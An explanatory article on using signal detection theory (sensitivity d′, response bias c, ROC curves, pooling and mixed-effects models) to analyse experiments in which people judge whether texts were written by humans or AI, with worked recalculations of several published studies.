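# Signal detection analysis of human raters judging AI-generated and human text

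## The judgement and its two components

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people choose between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists use it to separate how well someone can tell the possibilities apart from how readily that person gives one answer rather than the other. A count of correct answers does not distinguish between these. The theory fits a kind of experiment that has become common since language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write fluent prose. Researchers gather texts by people, have a model write counterparts, mix the two, and ask readers to say which is which.

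Readers often see one text at a time and click "human" or "AI". Participants in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) did this with 96 short news texts. For *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected 9,164 such judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After quality screening, about 59% of the judgements were correct, and the readers had a slight tendency to answer "human".

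Researchers usually compare these experiments by the share of correct answers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026, including only studies that yielded this figure. Most results were near the 50% expected from guessing. Only two of the 24 results on text had a confidence interval wholly above 50%, but the intervals are very wide because Ramos computed them from the number of raters rather than the number of judgements. Some readers do far better. The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) averaged 87.6% across nine languages.

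Readers may score near 50% because they cannot see any difference between the two kinds of text, or because they see a difference but still answer "human" to almost everything.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal skill

The analysis treats one of the two classes as the signal, which is the class the rater is trying to detect. Here the signal is AI-generated text. Each judgement then has one of four outcomes.

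| | Rater answers "AI" | Rater answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | Hit | Miss |
| Human text | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of AI texts that the rater calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human texts that the rater calls AI. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F together summarize the rater's judgements.

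Suppose that two raters, Ann and Ben, each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ben | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Ann and Ben are equally accurate. With equal numbers of each kind of text, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, so raters with the same gap between H and F get the same score, and the gap is 0.20 for both. But Ann answers "AI" a hundred times and is right in sixty of those cases, while Ben answers "AI" only forty times and is right in thirty, or three quarters. The last two columns show d′ (read "d-prime"), which measures sensitivity, and the criterion, c, which measures response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the text. Ben separates the two kinds of text better than Ann does, but he requires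 so much evidence before answering "AI" that his accuracy is no higher than hers.

A difference in percent correct can also suggest a difference in ability where there is none. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people taking a memory test for faces, one of them 84% correct and the other 74%. The 74% scorer recognised 98% of the old faces but also claimed to recognise half of the new ones. Once the analysis accounts for this tendency to claim recognition, both people have a d′ of 2.0.

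### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Thinking of the evidence as a single number helps explain where d′ and c come from. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines the sound of footsteps and a faint outline into one impression of how likely it is that a person is approaching. A reader of a suspicious text similarly combines word choice, typing errors, the tidiness of the argument and other cues into one impression of how much the text seems like AI.

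That impression varies from text to text, since some people write like machines and some machine texts seem very human. A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for human texts and one for AI texts. The AI curve lies further to the right if the reader has any ability to tell the texts apart. The reader sets a cut-off somewhere along the axis and answers "AI" to every text whose impression lies to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the AI curve that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the human curve.

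Moving the cut-off to the left raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and moving it to the right lowers both. Neither move changes sensitivity, which is the distance between the curves. Sensitivity can increase only if raters have better evidence or make better use of it.

Turning the picture into numbers requires the z-score, which any spreadsheet can compute. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

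Now put the middle of the human curve at 0 and the middle of the AI curve at d′, give both a standard deviation of 1, and call the position of the cut-off k. The share of the human curve to the right of k is F, which means that k = −z(F). The share of the AI curve to the right of k is H, which means that k = d′ − z(H). Setting the two expressions equal gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A rater with no preference for either answer would put the cut-off where the curves cross, halfway between their peaks, at d′/2. The criterion c is the distance of the actual cut-off from that neutral point, k − d′/2, which works out as

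c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard guide to the arithmetic, includes a good example for checking the calculation. The two curves are 2 standard deviations apart, and the cut-off is at 0.5, with 93.32% of the signal curve and 30.85% of the other curve to its right. The z-scores of those shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.50. This means the cut-off is half a standard deviation to the left of the neutral point, and the rater leans towards answering "yes, signal". Ben's z-scores are −0.52 and −1.28, so his d′ is 0.76 and his cut-off is 0.90 to the right of neutral. If he moved it to the neutral point and changed nothing else, he would be about 65% correct.

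Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is unaffected by response bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and that these assumptions cannot be tested in a task with only two possible answers. Collecting graded ratings or presenting texts in pairs partly avoids this problem.

A d′ of zero means that the two curves coincide. It can also be negative, which bias alone cannot cause. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which applies the same measures to language models judging German texts, explains that a preference for "human" shifts the criterion for all texts equally and cannot make human texts look more like AI than AI texts do. A reliably negative d′ means that the judge interprets the evidence backwards. This would happen if a reader took smooth prose as proof of a human author in a test where the AI texts were smooth and the human texts were not. WISE, a statistics-teaching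 website at Claremont Graduate University, gives the example of a construction worker who claims that noise has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a tone on 50% of the silent trials but on only 10% of the trials with a tone. His d′ is −1.28, whereas a deaf man's would be near zero, so he must have heard the tones to avoid reporting them so consistently. Small negative values, however, are often just sampling error.

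The cut-off depends on different things than sensitivity does. Landy names expectations and the consequences of errors as the two main influences. A reader who believes that AI texts are rare should want strong evidence before saying "AI", and so should a teacher for whom accusing an honest student is the worst possible mistake. The right remedy for missed detections depends on whether sensitivity or the cut-off is causing them. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' bias, so measures meant to restore sensitivity would not help. Similarly, teaching readers who miss most AI texts what to look for is sensible if their curves overlap, but would do little if they simply do not expect AI texts.

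### Radar and psychophysics

The older of signal detection theory's two roots is psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded with a book published in 1860. Fechner treated a sensation as a noisy measurement. Someone lifting two weights will sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier, and the frequency of such errors shows how far apart the two sensations are. But his successors mostly measured sensitivity by hits, with only rough corrections for false alarms.

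Signal detection theory also has roots in radar. An operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft, and one who reports every blip will never miss a plane. An article in Acoustics Today (2021) traces the mathematics to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers on ideal signal detectors in the 1950s. Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, extended them into a general theory, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard reference. The Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets* credits Swets with adapting an idea of Second World War radar experts to human decision making.

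Researchers studying memory, medical diagnosis and juries adopted signal detection theory, but Stanislaw and Todorov noted in 1999 that fewer than half of the studies that could have used it did so.

### One published table, step by step

Many papers on AI text don't report d′ but print enough numbers to compute it. One example is *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, by Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024). They took 60 abstracts on spine surgery from seven journals and had ChatGPT and Bard, then Google's chatbot, write new abstracts from the titles. Eight spine specialists, who all had more than ten years' experience and had reviewed for journals, each judged 30 abstracts taken at random from the whole set, for a total of 240 judgements.

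| | Called "AI" | Called "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI abstracts | 62 | 66 | 128 |
| Human abstracts | 49 | 63 | 112 |

The hit rate is 62/128, or 0.48, and the false-alarm rate is 49/112, or 0.44. Their z-scores are −0.04 and −0.16. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 0.12, and minus half their sum gives a c of about 0.10. The two distributions therefore overlap almost completely, and the specialist reviewers leaned very slightly towards answering "human". Both values may be noise, because if the 240 judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about −0.20 to 0.44 and the interval for c also includes zero. The pessimistic reading of a near-chance score holds in this case, since the reviewers' difficulty came from low sensitivity, with little contribution from bias.

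Kim and colleagues' percentages are harder to interpret than their table because they calculate "sensitivity" differently for the reviewers and for ZeroGPT, a commercial detection program that they ran on all 174 abstracts. In medical statistics, sensitivity means the hit rate, not d′. The reviewers' sensitivity of 56.3% is 63/112, the share of human abstracts that they recognised as human, so human text is the positive class. ZeroGPT's sensitivity of 74.6% is 85/114, the share of AI abstracts that it flagged. The figure comparable to ZeroGPT's 74.6% is 48.4%, the share of AI abstracts that the reviewers recognised as AI. ZeroGPT's d′ is about 1.44, compared with the reviewers' 0.12.

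Two more of Kim and colleagues' figures are wrong. They write that the reviewers recognised 55.9% of the AI abstracts, and give the fraction as 62/128, which is 48.4%. The 55.9% is 62/111, the share of "AI" verdicts that were right. They also give a mean detection rate of 53.8%, but the table shows 125 correct answers out of 240, or 52.1%. The reviewers called 129 of the 240 abstracts human, rightly or wrongly, which is 53.8%. If that is where the number comes from, the paper reports a measure of response bias as accuracy.

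### Which class is the signal, and which way c points

From here on, AI text is the signal, so a positive c means a lean towards "human" and a negative c means a lean towards "AI". Laubrock uses the same convention, as does *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of images. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* instead counts a human voice correctly called human as a hit, so a negative c there means a lean towards "human".

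Switching which class counts as the signal turns H into 1 − F and F into 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign. With human text as the signal, the spine reviewers still have a d′ of 0.12, but their c becomes −0.10.

The formula for c also varies. Stanislaw and Todorov include the minus sign, so that a positive value means reluctance to report a signal. Böckmann-Barthel (2026), in *Sensitivity index d'*, a shared MATLAB function, refers users to their article but uses the opposite convention, defining a positive c as a bias towards high hit and false-alarm rates. The Open Encyclopedia entry uses both conventions. Its text gives a c of −1 for a person who says "old" too readily, but its formula lacks the minus sign, and its table lists a c of +0.90 for someone with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40.

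Landy and WISE measure the criterion from the middle of the noise curve (here, the human one) instead of from the neutral point. For a participant with H = 0.82 and F = 0.24, WISE gives a criterion of 0.71, which looks like strong caution about answering "AI". Measured from the neutral point, the same participant's c is −0.10, a slight lean towards answering "AI".

When a paper reports H and F, readers can check the sign of c by adding them. If AI is the signal, a sum below 1 means c is positive and the raters leaned towards "human", while a sum above 1 means they leaned towards "AI".

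## How the analysis is done and where it can go wrong

The formulas for d′ and c turn a rater's answers into two numbers. They also work the other way, from the two numbers to the answers, and that direction makes the weak points of the method easier to see. Measure the evidence from the neutral point, so that the human curve has its middle at −d′/2, the AI curve has its middle at d′/2, and the cut-off is at c. The shares of the two curves to the right of the cut-off are then

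H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Φ(x), the inverse of z, is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. This model is called equal-variance because both curves have the same width. A rater with a d′ of 1 and no bias (c = 0) has a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, and is right 69% of the time. With the same d′, accuracy falls to 67% when c is 0.5 and to 62% when c is 1.

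Moderate bias therefore lowers accuracy only slightly. This probably explains why *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. It reanalysed 32,776 judgements from 14 lie detection experiments, in which people judged statements instead of texts. Percent correct is misleading mainly when raters strongly favour one answer, or when one group is much more biased than another.

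### The best place for the cut-off

How strongly a rater should favor answering "AI" or "human" depends on how common AI texts are and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a text leaves an impression of strength x. The likelihood ratio is the height of the AI curve at x divided by the height of the human curve there, and it measures how much more often AI texts leave this impression than human texts. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is e^(d′x), which is 1 at the neutral point (x = 0) and increases with x.

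By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text is AI are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the ratio of AI to human texts. Answering "AI" risks a false alarm and answering "human" risks a miss, so "AI" is the cheaper answer when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. This happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (human texts ÷ AI texts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

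The best cut-off is the point where e^(d′c) = β. Taking logarithms gives

c = ln β / d′.

Landy derives the same rule, with an extra d′/2 because he measures the cut-off from the middle of the noise curve.

A strong tendency to answer "human" can be a sensible response to weak evidence. A teacher might believe that AI wrote one essay in five and that a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed case. Then β is 4 × 3 = 12. If the teacher's d′ is 2, the best c is 1.24, and the teacher catches 40% of the AI essays and accuses about 1% of the honest students. If d′ is 1, the best c is 2.48, and the teacher catches only about 2% of the AI essays. With the spine reviewers' d′ of 0.12, the best c is above 20, which in practice means never answering "AI".

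When an experiment has equal numbers of AI and human texts and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best c is zero. But participants may not know the proportions. According to Landy, even people who do know them typically move the cut-off in the right direction but not far enough when one class is more common or one error is more serious. They may be working with distorted probabilities. Alternatively, the noise may not follow a bell curve, in which case the formula for the best cut-off is wrong and people may be behaving optimally.

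Comparing c between studies is risky because the neutral point depends on the texts. Suppose the human curve is centred at 0, the AI curve is centred at 1, and a rater's cut-off is also at 1. The neutral point is 0.5, so c is 0.5, a lean towards "human". With clumsier AI texts, whose curve is centred at 3, the neutral point moves to 1.5 and c becomes −0.5, although the rater's cut-off has not changed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for tests of when language models choose to act, and concludes that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable.

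They also found that the criterion c can partly reflect a bias toward a particular answer word. When they reversed the wording of their questions so that "No" meant "act", they found that four of the 16 models tested had seemed reluctant to act mostly because of a bias toward answering "No". Researchers could check human raters in the same way by asking some whether a person wrote the text and others whether an AI did.

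Some papers report β, computed from the rater's actual cut-off, as their measure of bias. Since ln β = c × d′, this β is close to 1 whenever d′ is close to 0, however biased the raters are. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work with two teammates each in a ten-minute text chat and then judge whether each teammate was human. Participants had not been told that some teammates were AI agents. The hit rate was 0.317 and the false-alarm rate 0.276, for a d′ of 0.12. Yan and colleagues describe their β of 1.065 as a slight tendency towards "human", but the same rates give a c of 0.54, which indicates a larger bias.

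### Ratings and the ROC curve

A rater who gives graded answers reveals several cut-offs at once. Suppose someone rates 100 AI texts and 100 human texts on a four-point scale.

| | Surely human | Probably human | Probably AI | Surely AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 12 | 19 | 31 | 38 |
| Human texts | 42 | 27 | 21 | 10 |

Counting only "surely AI" as an "AI" answer gives a hit rate of 0.38 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Adding "probably AI" raises them to 0.69 and 0.31, and adding "probably human" raises them to 0.88 and 0.58. Across the three cutoffs, c falls from 0.79 to 0 to −0.69, while d′ stays between 0.97 and 0.99.

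The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the rater never answers "AI", to the top right corner, where the rater always does. If the rater cannot tell the texts apart, the curve is the diagonal between these corners, and the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5. An AUC of 1 means the rater separates the texts perfectly.

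AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gives stronger evidence of AI than a randomly chosen human text. In the equal-variance model the difference between the two pieces of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. So AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

For the ratings in the table, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.74 and a d′ of 0.90. The model's smooth curve gives 0.76 and about 0.98. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate sensitivity, and by more when the scale has few steps.

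Naturalness ratings can be analyzed in the same way if low naturalness counts as evidence of AI. The AUC is then the chance that an AI text gets a lower rating than a human text, with ties counting as half. It measures how well perceived naturalness separates the two classes, not how well the same people would identify who wrote the text if asked, since a reader may find a text stilted and still believe a person wrote it.

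Ratings can also detect differences that verdicts miss. Yan and colleagues' participants rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.10 for AI agents and 5.40 for people. The confidence intervals imply a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. This is small but statistically reliable, whereas the confidence interval for d′ from the verdicts includes zero.

### When one curve is wider than the other

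The two curves can differ in width. Texts from a single model may vary less than texts by hundreds of people, while texts from a mix of models and prompts may vary more. In Yan and colleagues' ratings, the AI agents varied more (standard deviation roughly 1.8) than the people (roughly 1.5), perhaps partly because the researchers had told some agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian.

Suppose the middles of the curves are 1 unit apart, and the standard deviation is 1 for human texts and 1.5 for AI texts. A lenient rater with a cut-off at the middle of the human curve has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, which gives a d′ of 0.67. A strict rater with a cut-off 2 units higher has rates of 0.25 and 0.02, which gives a d′ of 1.33. The strict rater seems twice as sensitive even though both raters have the same evidence.

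Ratings can show whether the human and AI curves have different widths. With z-scores on both axes, the ROC curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the human curve divided by that of the AI curve. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the slope in the example is 0.67. AUC is still a fair measure when the widths differ, and in the example it is 0.71. The formula √2 · z(AUC) then gives 0.78, which is the distance between the centers of the two curves divided by the root mean square (a kind of average) of their standard deviations.

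Curves of unequal width also cross twice, so a single cut-off is no longer the best rule. As Landy explains, if the signal curve is wider, an ideal observer would answer "signal" for very low values as well as very high ones. In the example, this observer would judge a text to be AI-generated if it looked extraordinarily human.

A slope other than 1 can result from mixing easy and hard items, even if the human and AI curves have the same width for each kind of text. Pratte et al. (2010) illustrate this for memory tests. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, and half the AI texts average 0.5 above the human mean while the other half average 2.5 above it, the combined AI curve has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the slope is about 0.7.

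### Choosing between two texts

In a forced-choice task, the rater sees one human and one AI text and has to say which is AI. The sensible strategy is to pick the text with the stronger evidence of AI, which is correct with probability Φ(d′/√2), the same expression as for AUC. A rater with a d′ of 1 gets 76% of pairs right but at most 69% of single texts when half of them are AI, so a higher percentage in a forced-choice study than in a single-text study does not mean its raters were better.

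Some researchers also compute z(H) − z(F) for forced choice, treating pairs with the AI text on the left, for example, as the signal. H is then the share of those pairs in which the rater picks the left text, and F is the share of the other pairs in which the rater picks the left text. For the reader with a d′ of 1, H is 0.76 and F is 0.24, so the difference of their z-scores is 1.41. Dividing by √2 gives the correct d′ of 1. Without the division, d′ from forced choice is 41% higher than d′ from single texts for equally good readers.

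Forced choice removes any preference for the answer "human", since each pair contains one text of each kind. Readers can still prefer the left or right text, or the first or second, and Landy notes that such preferences are common in perception experiments. They lower percent correct a little. If the reader with a d′ of 1 favours the left side enough to have an H of 0.87 and an F of 0.38, accuracy drops to 74%, which converts to a d′ of 0.92. Dividing the difference between the z-scores of H and F by √2 still gives the correct d′.

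### Perfect scores and short tests

A rater who recognises all ten AI texts has a hit rate of 1, and the z-score of 1 is infinite. One remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of AI texts and to the number of human texts. The corrected hit rate is then 10.5/11, or 0.95. If the rater also mistakes two of ten human texts for AI, the corrected false-alarm rate is 2.5/11, or 0.23, and d′ is 2.44.

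Another remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov described in 1999 as the most common, changes only rates of 0 or 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with the log-linear correction by simulating tests of 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear correction always gave an average d′ below the true value, but it was usually the less biased of the two. The other rule could overestimate or underestimate d′. In a test of 100 trials with a true d′ of 1 and a lenient observer whose false-alarm rate was 0.95, it gave an average d′ of 0.56.

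The shrinkage is serious in short tests. If an unbiased reader judges five AI-generated and five human texts, the corrected d′ will average about 1.75 when the true value is 2, and about 2.3 when it is 3. Studies that give each participant only a few texts will therefore underestimate how well their best readers can distinguish the two.

When a rater judges one AI text and one human text, the corrected d′ can take only three values: 1.35 if both answers are right, −1.35 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. The people in Yan and colleagues' mixed groups were in this position, as each judged one AI and one human teammate. Yan and colleagues found that individual d′ values clustered around zero and concluded that the average did not hide a minority of skilled detectors. Two judgements per person cannot show this, because a perfect detector would score 1.35, and so would a quarter of people who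 guess by tossing a coin.

### Pooling raters and texts

Most published tables pool the answers of all raters, which lowers d′ if the raters have different cut-offs. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has a c of 1 and the other a c of −1. The first has a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, and the second has rates of 0.96 and 0.60. The pooled rates are 0.68 and 0.32, which give a d′ of 0.94 and a c of 0. The pooled figures are those of an unbiased and rather poor rater, but both raters are biased and have a higher d′. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a single rater's cut-off shifts during the test.

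Computing d′ for each rater and averaging the results avoids this loss but needs enough texts per rater. In simulations, Hautus (1997, *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*) found that pooling was less biased than averaging when each person had few trials and more biased when each had many. The number of trials at which averaging becomes less biased depends on the true d′, the average response bias and how much the criteria vary.

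Averaging over raters does not account for differences between texts. Some human texts look AI-generated to nearly every rater, and some AI texts look human to nearly every rater. Rouder and Lu, in a tutorial on memory experiments, show that ignoring such differences between participants or items makes the estimate of sensitivity too low, and that collecting more data does not correct this. Rouder, Morey and Pratte (2015) think researchers keep aggregating because they do not know what else to do. Each person normally judges each item once, and researchers cannot calculate a hit rate from a single yes-or-no answer.

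Pooling also makes results look more certain than they are. A thousand judgements by 50 people on 20 texts are not independent, since one odd text affects 50 of them. When researchers generalise to AI writing as a whole, their sample size is the number of AI texts, and recruiting more raters does not increase it.

### What to do with "not sure"

When a study offers raters a third answer, such as "not sure", how the analysis treats it affects the results. In Yan and colleagues' study, participants judged AI agents to be AI 217 times and human 358 times, and were unsure 110 times. They judged human teammates to be AI 245 times and human 495 times, and were unsure 147 times. Yan and colleagues write that they did not force the unsure answers into either category, but they calculated their rates by dividing by all judgements, which counts "not sure" as not answering "AI".

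| Treatment of "not sure" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "human" | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Sensitivity stays close to zero throughout, but the lean towards "human" ranges from almost absent to substantial. It makes sense to treat "not sure" as the middle of a three-point rating scale, so that the first and last rows are two cut-offs on one ROC curve.

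Leaving out the "not sure" answers is harmless here only because d′ is so low. For example, a rater with a d′ of 1 might answer "not sure" whenever the evidence lies within half a standard deviation of the neutral point. Leaving out those answers removes the hardest third or so of the texts and raises the measured d′ to 1.41, with a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24. Counting them as "human" instead gives a hit rate of 0.50, a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the true d′ of 1.

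### A regression that lets raters and texts vary

The equal-variance model is already a regression equation. Let x be ½ for an AI text and −½ for a human text. Then both of its formulas become

P(answer "AI") = Φ(−c + d′x).

Statisticians call this a probit model. Its intercept is −c and its slope is d′. A mixed-effects version adds a personal adjustment to the intercept and slope for each rater, and an adjustment to the intercept for each text:

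P(answer "AI") = Φ(−(c + cᵣ) + (d′ + dᵣ)x + tⱼ).

Here cᵣ and dᵣ are how far rater r's c and d′ are from the average rater's, and tⱼ is how much more text j looks like AI than other texts of its class. The software estimates the average c and d′ and how widely these adjustments vary. It moves extreme raters' estimates towards the average, most strongly for raters with few answers, so perfect scores need no correction.

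*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) explains the same method for lie detection, where judges try to tell lies from truths rather than AI texts from human ones. Its example uses synthetic data, modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judge 40 videos. The estimated c is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.47, so the judges lean towards believing people. The estimated d′ is 0.004, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating the 4,240 judgements as independent would narrow that interval to about ±0.08 and would suggest that the judges have practically no ability to detect lies. Zloteanu and Vuorre conclude instead that the study needs more data.

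The method extends easily to group comparisons. If the model includes a term for rater training, the coefficient for training gives the change in c with its sign reversed, and the interaction between training and x gives the change in d′. Zloteanu and Vuorre use Bayesian estimation, while *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* argues for maximum likelihood over the usual practice of computing d′ for each person and then testing the results.

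A mixed model gives a larger d′ than a pooled table because the two use slightly different scales. In the pooled analysis, differences between texts add to the width of the two curves. The mixed model separates out these differences and measures d′ against the noise that remains. If the adjustments for texts have a standard deviation of 0.75 and those for raters' criteria have one of 0.5, a d′ of 1 in the mixed model corresponds to about 0.74 in a pooled table. The pooled figure is suited to predicting how well an unknown reader will do on an unknown text, while the mixed model's figure is better for comparing readers or conditions. The mixed model requires the individual judgements, so anyone recomputing d′ from published totals can get only the pooled figure, usually with an interval that is too narrow.

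### When sensitivity is negative

A negative d′ means that raters call human texts AI more often than they call AI texts AI. In the equal-variance model, bias alone cannot cause this. The model gives the rate of "AI" responses as Φ(d′/2 − c) for AI texts and Φ(−d′/2 − c) for human texts, where the criterion c represents bias. Because Φ always increases, the first rate can be lower than the second only if d′ is negative, whatever the value of c.

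A negative d′ can arise by chance. With 100 judgements of AI-generated text, 100 of human text and a true d′ of zero, the estimate falls outside ±0.35 about one time in twenty. Some participants may also mix up the two answers (Stanislaw and Todorov), or the researcher may have swapped the labels in the data (Zloteanu and Vuorre). If none of these explanations applies, the raters are probably misreading a cue.

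The proof can fail in two ways, one of which is that the curves have different widths. If the human curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a rater with a strict cut-off at 1.5 will label 5% of AI texts and 7% of human texts as AI. The calculated d′ is then −0.17, even though AI texts look more like AI to the rater on average.

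Pooling raters who saw different proportions of AI texts can also make d′ negative. Suppose two raters each have a d′ of 0.5. One has a c of −1 and judges 10 AI texts and 90 human ones, while the other has a c of 1 and judges 90 AI texts and 10 human ones. Pooling their judgements gives a hit rate of 0.29, a false-alarm rate of 0.71 and a d′ of −1.09. Yan and colleagues' design could have had this problem, since some participants had only human teammates and others only AI ones. They therefore also analysed the mixed groups separately, and d′ was near zero there too. The most convincing evidence that readers misread a cue is a negative d′ within individual raters who saw equal numbers of AI and human texts and had no extreme bias.

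### One number for many cues

The signal detection model places each text on a single axis, although readers can draw on many kinds of evidence, such as vocabulary, errors, structure and plausibility. An ideal reader would lose nothing by this, because they could combine all the cues into one number, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that combination is in AI texts than in human ones. Real readers may attend to typing errors in one text and tone in the next, or give most weight to a cue that doesn't distinguish the two. Their d′ measures how far apart AI and human texts are on the impressions they form, and this separation may be much smaller than an ideal reader could achieve.

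Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features of the chats, including how often each teammate used function words (such as "the" and "of") and how varied their vocabulary was. On groups it had not seen, the model separated AI agents from people with an AUC of 0.983, equivalent to a d′ of about 3, whereas the participants had a d′ of 0.12. When participants judged a teammate to be AI, they tended to cite fast replies, repetition and a scripted manner, which had little to do with whether the teammate was AI.

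The analysis also assumes that the evidence follows a bell-shaped distribution. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, a tutorial, gives the usual justification, that the evidence is the sum of many unknown sources of noise. This is less plausible when some texts contain a giveaway, such as a phrase in which a chatbot refers to itself. Suppose a fifth of AI texts contain one and the rest are indistinguishable from human texts. A rater who answers "AI" to every text with a giveaway and to 1% of the other texts has a d′ of 1.51. A rater who spots the same giveaways but answers "AI" to half of the other texts has a d′ of 0.25. The ROC curve in this case is a straight line, as in the threshold models that Landy describes as alternatives to signal detection theory.

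Plain "human" or "AI" answers cannot reveal such problems because they provide only two rates, which a model with two parameters always fits perfectly. A four-point scale provides six rates, and the model then has four parameters (three cut-offs and one d′), which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing it. Researchers can then check whether the ROC curve on z-score axes is straight and whether its slope is 1, although a mixture of easy and hard texts can also change the slope. They can also have the same readers judge both single texts and pairs. If the readers' d′ for single texts is 1, they should get about 76% of pairs right.

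A more direct test would need an independent measure of how much evidence each item contains. Dong and colleagues built one for questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, by calculating how much each action would help. The language models they tested responded to whether an action would help but hardly at all to how much, and a step function predicted their answers as well as a smooth curve did. A comparable scale for authorship seems hard to define, because the strength of a cue depends on which people and models wrote the texts.

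## Experiments in which readers judge one text at a time

Many experiments show readers one text at a time, and papers that cite them often summarize the results in a phrase. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon book reviews, describes accuracy of 50–52% as "essentially coinflip performance". But such a score can result from a d′ of zero, a strong bias, a slightly negative d′, or a d′ of 0.3 that the study is too small to detect. Even when a paper gives only the percentage correct, that figure limits the possible values of d′.

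### News items of fifty words

Chein and colleagues ran the fullest early experiment to use signal detection measures. Their human texts were news items and science stories from Facebook and X, and they favoured posts from 2011 to 2014 to keep out AI writing. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the AI counterparts from one-line prompts, such as a request for a 30-word headline about heart disease. Each participant judged all 96 texts, which averaged about 50 words, and the analysis covers 187 people.

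Participants judged 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI texts correctly. H is therefore 0.53 and F is 0.39, which gives a pooled d′ of 0.35 and a c of 0.10. The slight lean towards "human" barely affected their accuracy, since an unbiased reader with the same d′ would also be right 57% of the time. However, Chein and colleagues had removed seven people who pressed the same button on more than 90% of trials, so these figures exclude the most biased participants.

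They also computed d′ for each person. The average was 0.40, slightly above the pooled value, as expected if readers have different cut-offs, and the standard deviation was 0.56. With 48 texts of each kind, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.26, so most of the spread reflects real differences in skill. The best tenth of participants were right more than 70% of the time, and all had a d′ above 1. If true skill follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.5, and roughly one reader in five has a true d′ of zero or less.

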